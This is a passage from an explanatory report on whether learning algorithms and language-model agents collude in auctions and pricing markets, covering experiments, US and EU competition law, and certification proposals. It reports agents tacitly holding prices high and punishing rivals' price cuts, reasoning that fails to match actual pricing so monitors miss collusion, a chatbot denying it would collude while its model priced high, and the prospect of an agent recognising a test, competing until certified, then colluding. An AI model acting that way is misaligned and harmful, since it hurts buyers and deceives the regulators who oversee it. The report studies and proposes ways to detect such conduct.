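Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In their game, suppliers choose between a fair price and a collusive price 30% higher. If all of them choose the higher price, they share the contract at that price. If any supplier chooses the fair price, those who chose the higher one earn nothing.

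Sadoune and colleagues tested several learning algorithms in runs of 100 auctions, repeating each run 100 times. For four of the five algorithms in the main results, two equal suppliers both bid the high price in only 3% to 16% of auctions. With five suppliers, all of them did so in at most 2%. They concluded that auctions won by the lowest price generally resist tacit collusion.

The exception was the UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm, which favours options that have paid well or that it has seldom tried. Two equal suppliers using it both chose the high price in 58% of auctions. UCB makes no random choices, so identical copies with the same experience make the same choice. One seldom undercuts the other, so they get little data on how profitable undercutting would be, and the high price looks better because they nearly always choose it together. With five suppliers of different strengths,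 they did so in only 8% of auctions.

This could matter for suppliers that use the same language model, since their bids might also move together. But language models' outputs are usually somewhat random, and the suppliers' costs and instructions would often differ.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because collusion is much more profitable in Tai's auctions. The table compares the two studies' auctions for two equal suppliers, with a low bid of 1/6 and a high bid of 2/3 in Tai's version.

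| Profit per supplier | Tai's auctions | Two-price game |
|---|---|---|
| Both bid low | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Both bid high | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| One undercuts the other's high bid | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Discount factor needed to sustain high bids | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Colluding quadruples a supplier's profit in Tai's auctions but adds only 30% in the two-price game, where a supplier therefore has less to lose if the others retaliate. The last row uses the same calculation as the earlier pricing games and assumes that both suppliers bid low permanently after one undercuts. With five equal suppliers, the two-price game would require a discount factor of about 0.93 to sustain collusion.

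The programs in the two-price game also had far less time to learn. One of them still made different choices from its rival in 47% of auctions, close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce. Three of the five algorithms used no auction history except their own past earnings. The other two used running averages, which make a single price cut harder to detect, whereas Tai's programs received their rival's exact previous bid.

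A split result doesn't always mean competition either. Sadoune and colleagues point out that suppliers could be taking turns to win, so counting only the auctions in which everyone chose the high price may miss some coordination.

### Language models as drug suppliers

*ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates China's national drug purchasing programme using data on 325 drugs. Companies submit sealed bids below a price ceiling, and the few lowest bidders share a guaranteed volume of sales. Losing companies can still sell some of the drug elsewhere.

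In the main test, each supplier ran on Qwen3, a large language model from Alibaba. The prompt listed the supplier's production cost and market share, the price ceiling, the number of winners and the results of the supplier's last three decisions. The suppliers bid for 50 rounds, and every five rounds the software prompted them to reconsider their strategy.

The language models predicted the actual winner in 66% of cases, compared with 64% for simple rules and 75% for programs trained by trial and error. The trained programs also earned more, but they had 1,000 sessions of 50 rounds to learn from, whereas the language models had only one. Matching past winners doesn't prove good bidding, since the real companies may have bid badly.

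Some of the language models' bids were clearly too low. In one example, two of three companies would win, and one supplier's cost was 0.1886 yuan per tablet. According to its prompt, its last bid of 0.245 was 73% below the market average, but it raised the bid only to 0.25. If that average refers to the other two companies' bids, at least one of them had bid about 0.91 or more, so the supplier could have more than tripled its price and still beaten that bid.

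In another example, a supplier bid exactly its cost of 0.0167, leaving no profit on its guaranteed sales. The model's output explained this as a way to defend its market position. Across all the simulations, 1.3% of bids were below cost, although the prompt gave cost as the minimum bid. Wang and colleagues attribute these bids to small numerical errors as the models lowered their bids towards cost.

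Other suppliers bid very high. One with a cost of about 222 yuan bid 2,320, just below the ceiling of 2,400. Such a bid could reflect coordination or weak competition. Wang and colleagues didn't compare prices with an equilibrium or test how suppliers responded to undercutting, so their results provide little evidence for or against collusion. Tolety's auctions, where small groups of language models held out for larger payouts, provide more direct evidence of collusion by suppliers.

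Wang and colleagues also compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a version of Qwen3 on seven drugs. Qwen3 won more often (62% of the time, compared with 57%) and made more profit (85 million yuan, compared with 53 million). These profits depend on estimated costs, because companies keep their real costs secret. The researchers drew each cost at random from a range based on the type of company, such as 11.5% to 30% of the price ceiling for smaller makers of generic drugs.

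In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supply contracts instead of bidding for them. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against models from other developers, so success in one kind of purchasing may not carry over to another. How patient the prompt told each agent to be had the largest effect on how the two sides divided the gains. A company can choose that level of patience independently of what a delay would actually cost it.

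None of these simulations tests the reversed winner's curse, because no supplier has to estimate its own cost. Tai sets the cost to zero, the two-price game fixes it in advance, and Wang and colleagues tell each supplier its exact cost. Zheng and colleagues made retailers estimate what stock was worth, but those retailers were buyers, bidding upwards.

Dyer and colleagues' auctions could be used to test whether a language model allows for error in its cost estimate. Suppose the model receives an estimate of $150 that could be off by up to $12. Against three rivals, it needs to bid at least $157.20 to break even on average if its estimate is the lowest, and the equilibrium bid is about $162. If the estimate could be off by up to $24, those figures rise to $164.40 and $174. A model that treats the estimate as its actual cost would have no reason to bid more when the possible error is larger.

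## How can cautious bidding be told from collusion?

When a bidder bids below its own estimate, the seller cannot tell why from the bid alone. The bidder may be correcting for the winner's curse, colluding with its rivals, or making an error, as GPT-4o did when it bid below its value in second-price auctions.

Average prices can't reliably separate cautious bidding from collusion, because overbidding can hide collusion. Take a first-price auction with four bidders, e = 12 and an item worth 100. In equilibrium every bidder deducts 12 from its signal, and the price averages 95.2. Suppose instead that three bidders collude by deducting 40, while the fourth deducts only 4.8. The fourth bidder wins every time, and since its signal averages 100, it pays 95.2 on average, the same as the competitive price. The collusion would show only in the individual bids or in a wider scatter of prices.

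### One bid, three causes

An investigator has to change the auction and watch how the bids respond to tell the causes apart. Suppose four bidders of the same type compete in repeated second-price auctions for a common-value item, with e = 12, and a bidder with a signal of 100 bids 94. A careful bidder does this because the equilibrium deduction is 6. A habitual bidder does it because it takes 6% off any number in its prompt. A colluding bidder treats its signal as the item's value and would bid 100 if it competed, but it has learned that everyone pays less when everyone bids 6 lower.

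| Bid on a signal of 100 | Careful | Habitual | Colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original auctions | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Seven bidders instead of four | 91.4 | 94 | up to 100 |
| No record of rivals' bids | 94 | 94 | up to 100 |
| Programs that always deduct 6 as rivals | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| After the software makes one rival bid its full signal | 93 to 94 | 94 | 100 or more for a while |
| A single auction | 94 | 94 | 100 |

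A careful bidder lowers its bid when it faces more rivals, because the winner's curse is stronger, while colluding bidders tend to raise theirs, because it is harder for a larger group to keep bids low. The other four tests distinguish the colluding bidder from the other two, since its low bid depends on rivals being able to notice it and respond later.

Careful and colluding bidders should also respond to the forced bid in opposite ways. A colluding bidder punishes the rival by bidding more. A careful bidder who expects the rival to keep bidding aggressively should lower its bid to about 93, because beating a more aggressive rival suggests that the item is worth less.

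In this example, the colluding bidder's overbidding offsets its collusion, so the seller still gets the competitive price. If the bidder's owner installed software that deducted another 6 to prevent the winner's curse, the bid would fall to 88. Preventing overbidding can therefore expose collusion that the overbidding had hidden, but it also lowers the price the seller gets.

Each test can mislead. In a first-price auction with private values, competitive bids also rise with the number of bidders, so a rise alone doesn't show that collusion has collapsed. Hiding past bids removes information that bidders need to compete as well as information they need to collude, and Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning programs competed more when they were given the bid that would have won. Replacement rivals must also not respond to what the model does. When Bichler and colleagues paired language models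 with simple pricing rules, the models set high prices and the rules then followed them.

### Which tests have researchers run?

Two studies from autumn 2026 add to the experiments in earlier sections. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, forced agents to defect in simulated markets. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared agents' written reasoning with their prices in markets with two and three sellers.

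| Test | Language-model studies that ran it |
|---|---|
| More rivals | Tolety; Shah and colleagues; Keppo and colleagues; Lee and Park |
| Less information about rivals | Keppo and colleagues; Bichler and colleagues; Yao and colleagues |
| Programs as rivals | Bichler and colleagues; Keppo and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Forced deviation | Tran and Yu; Yao and colleagues |
| A single round, or agents told to ignore the future | Shah and colleagues; Keppo and colleagues; Tran and Yu; Yao and colleagues |

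Researchers have run most of these tests in pricing games. No study appears to have run the full set on language models in one auction, or to have forced a deviation in a standard auction. Fish and colleagues ran none of these tests on their two GPT-4 bidders, so those bids of 77% of value could reflect either restraint or habit.

Lee and Park's results show how changing the number of rivals can help distinguish caution from collusion. They measured the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers captured. With a third seller, that share fell from 98% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 56% to 27% for GPT-5 and from 37% to 19% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A fixed pricing habit would not explain Sonnet's drop, because three sellers who kept charging 1.90, close to the two-seller monopoly price, would still have captured about 96%. But erratic pricing also lowers the share,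 and Sonnet's results varied widely between runs.

### Forcing one seller to break ranks

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou set three conditions for calling learning programs' behaviour collusive. Undercutting must be profitable in the short run, rivals must punish it, and the high prices must disappear when the programs give no weight to future profits. They also check whether rivals return to their old prices after the punishment. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 bidders meet the first condition, but nobody has tested the other two on them.

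Tran and Yu test directly whether one seller punishes another for cutting its price. They copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, usually by 10%. They then compare the other seller's next prices in the copy and the original. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any lasting difference should come from the cut. The test worked well for models run on the researchers' own computers. When there was no cut, these models gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of cases. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23% to 45%, which makes the comparison noisier.

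Even without collusion, a seller in this market who cares only about current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each 1.00 that its rival cuts. Tran and Yu therefore call a response punishment only if it is larger than that and the rival's cut is unprofitable. Q-learning sellers, used to check the method, met this standard and lowered their prices by 1.30 for each 1.00 that a rival cut.

The clearest result comes from Tran and Yu, who trained one version of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each version then faced a copy of itself, both pairs charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When a seller in the first pair cut its price by 10%, its rival didn't respond and the seller gained. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut in full and the seller lost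 money. Only the second pair could therefore deter price cuts, even though both charged the same prices.

Even that enforcement was weak. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs of the second kind produced a pair that made a 10% cut unprofitable.

Among nine untrained pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals' price cuts. It lowered its price by 1.01 for each 1.00 that a rival cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller focused on current profit. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

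These results also weaken earlier evidence from Fish and colleagues, who inferred that sellers were punishing each other because one seller's price tended to follow the other's. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, when they told it to consider only the current period and it therefore had no reason to punish a rival.

Changing the currency can show whether models are setting prices out of habit. If every cost and value is ten times as large, equilibrium prices should be ten times as large too, whether the sellers compete or collude. In six of seven settings tested with open models, prices shifted relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, which suggests that the models were reacting to the numbers in the prompt.

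The forced-deviation test could work in auctions, but each bidder would need the same value and signal in both versions. Otherwise a bidder might raise its bid because it received a higher signal, and the investigator would mistake this for punishment.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

An agent's written plan can reveal an error, as it often did in Zhu and colleagues' second-price auctions. A plan that treats a signal as the item's actual value would also suggest a mistake about uncertainty.

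Plans are weaker evidence of collusion, because an agent can write about cooperating without doing anything to enforce it. Agrawal and colleagues scored sellers' written plans for signs of coordination. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send messages, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated. As pricing agents, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate.

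The opposite error is also possible, since an agent can collude without writing anything suspicious. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 position paper, tested this by altering a small DeepSeek reasoning model's internal activity while it wrote. Depending on the alteration, two copies of the model captured from 1% to 78% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. But when another copy judged the written reasoning, its estimate of the chance of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%. A panel of seven models did no better at telling the two extremes apart.

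This shows that a model's prices can fail to match its reasoning, but it doesn't show how often that happens in an unaltered model. Fish and colleagues did find a link between reasoning and prices in GPT-4, whose prices rose when the researchers inserted a plan to avoid price wars.

Lee and Park found that agents can reason honestly and still not compete. They checked whether the rivals an agent wrote about were the ones whose past prices helped to predict its own. With three sellers, GPT-5 did best on this measure but still earned more than competitive sellers would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about every rival, but in one typical run the prices showed only one of the six possible links between sellers. This may be weak evidence of dishonesty, because when sellers hold their prices steady, there are few movements to predict. A second measure checked whether agents' pricing matched their stated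 intentions. The Claude models did best on it, because they wrote that they meant to cooperate and priced accordingly.

Asking an agent whether it would collude is no substitute for testing it. ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't help with collusion, although GPT-4 had set prices well above the competitive level in their experiments. A company could rely on such an answer in good faith and still deploy an agent that keeps prices high.

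### What competition law reaches

To prosecute collusion, US law generally requires an agreement, or "meeting of the minds", between competitors. If two companies separately instruct their agents to maximise profit, and the agents learn to hold bids down without communicating, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Tai concludes that such conduct by suppliers' bidding programs may be difficult or impossible to prosecute, and notes that people can do the same.

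The legal position is different when companies share a tool. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, described how prosecutors think about this in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, in which the tool is the hub, each company that uses it is a spoke, and an agreement among those companies is the rim. The companies may have formed a cartel if they have such an agreement; otherwise, each merely has a contract with a software supplier.

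Courts have reached different results in cases about pricing software. In December 2024 a Seattle court allowed a price-fixing case against Yardi, a supplier of property software, to continue. Courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not properly alleged an agreement among the hotels. According to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, the Justice Department argued in a 2025 health-insurance case that competitors who jointly use a pricing algorithm can break the law even if they don't always use it in the same way.

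The department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, shows that it considers it dangerous for competitors' private data to flow into the software and detailed results to flow back out. The settlement doesn't ban pricing by algorithm, but RealPage must use rental data at least 12 months old and may not report rental prices for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor oversees the company's compliance.

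Glad applied the same thinking to language models. Suppose two competitors give private information about prices or capacity to the same model, and each understands that its data will shape the advice the other receives. If both follow that advice, the model could be the hub of an illegal agreement. For bidders, the equivalent would be a shared agent that uses one company's confidential estimates to advise its rival. Companies that simply choose the same public model don't fit this example, even if the model's shared errors make their bids move together.

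A model's instructions show what people intended. Glad ties intent to the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. A prompt like the one Yao and colleagues used, which set low-bid cooperation as the goal, would count against a company that wrote it, but prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement with a rival. Messages in which two companies' agents settle on a price would come much closer to proving one.

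Automated bidding also leaves more evidence than a private conversation. Glad noted that software can record every bid, query to a model and change of settings. Investigators could use these records to rebuild an agent and test how it responds to a forced deviation. Investigators also still rely on insiders. In January 2026 the department announced its first whistleblower reward, $1 million for information that led to charges of bid-rigging in online auctions of used vehicles.

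Glad's speech was not a court ruling, and he said he was not announcing a new basis for charges. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 prosecution involving such an algorithm ended in a plea deal, and the Justice Department chose civil charges over criminal ones in the housing cases.

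California's Assembly Bill 325, now law, makes it easier to bring civil claims of collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy, according to *Collusion Risks*. The European Union and the United Kingdom prohibit "concerted practices" as well as agreements, which covers some coordination that falls short of a formal deal. But companies there may still adapt independently to what their rivals do, so tacit collusion between separate agents raises much the same difficulty.

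### Certifying agents before they enter a market

*Collusion Risks* proposes testing agents in advance to avoid having to prove collusion later. Reasoning agents would need a certificate before making decisions that affect markets, and their owners would have to show that the agents compete.

The argument rests partly on how badly simple instructions worked. Two copies of the DeepSeek model charged 1.67 on average when told to maximise profit, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, they charged 1.90 and earned less. This failure is partly due to the model being small, as GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini sellers lowered their prices when told not to collude, but they think regulators could not yet check compliance with prompt rules in practice.

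Under the proposal, testers would keep the test markets secret and replace them often, so developers could not train for them. They would judge agents by prices and profits instead of written reasoning. Each agent would face copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors. The certificate would cover a fixed prompt template, and changing the prompt or retraining the model would void it.

*Collusion Risks* answers several objections:

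- Simulated markets are too simple to predict real behaviour. The reply is that real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which may make collusion easier. That is plausible for some markets, but real ones also have changing costs and new entrants.
- People may lawfully match a rival's prices, so a stricter rule for software would be unfair. The reply is that the law tolerates this only because people find tacit collusion hard to sustain, whereas agents may not.
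- Existing law and later monitoring are enough. The reply is that investigators may find high prices but no evidence of who caused them or why.
- Certification would burden companies too early, while models are still changing fast. The reply is that regulators who wait may be unable to prove or undo the harm.

An agent might also recognise the test, compete until it is certified and then collude. The proposal compares this to Volkswagen cars that passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road. It suggests examining a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test.

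Prices and profits can't identify collusion. Tran and Yu's trained sellers earned profits above the competitive level without any enforcement, although *Collusion Risks* treats such profits as possible only through collusion. Simpler software did the same in Bichler and colleagues' tests, where two copies of the UCB algorithm ended near the highest allowed price even though each learned only from its own profits. A regulator may still reasonably reject such an agent to protect buyers, since high prices hurt them whatever the cause, but failing a test based on prices or profits would not prove that the agent's owner had joined a cartel.

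A certificate for a model and prompt would also have to cover the surrounding software, because the form of an agent's market history affected prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments.

Another approach is to audit an agent's past decisions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a test based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by systematically replacing its prices with others, given what its rivals charged. A seller who repeatedly ignores profitable price cuts has high regret. The test can miss high prices if the regulator knows little about the seller's costs, because a high enough cost would justify them. It would flag Fish and colleagues' low GPT-4 bids, but it would also flag a bidder who bids badly without colluding.

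For common-value auctions, a certificate or audit would need a benchmark that allows for the winner's curse. With four bidders and e = 12, an examiner who expected first-price bids close to the signal would reject an agent that correctly deducted 12 from its signal and pass one that deducted only 2, even though the second agent would lose an average of 5.2 when it won with the highest signal.
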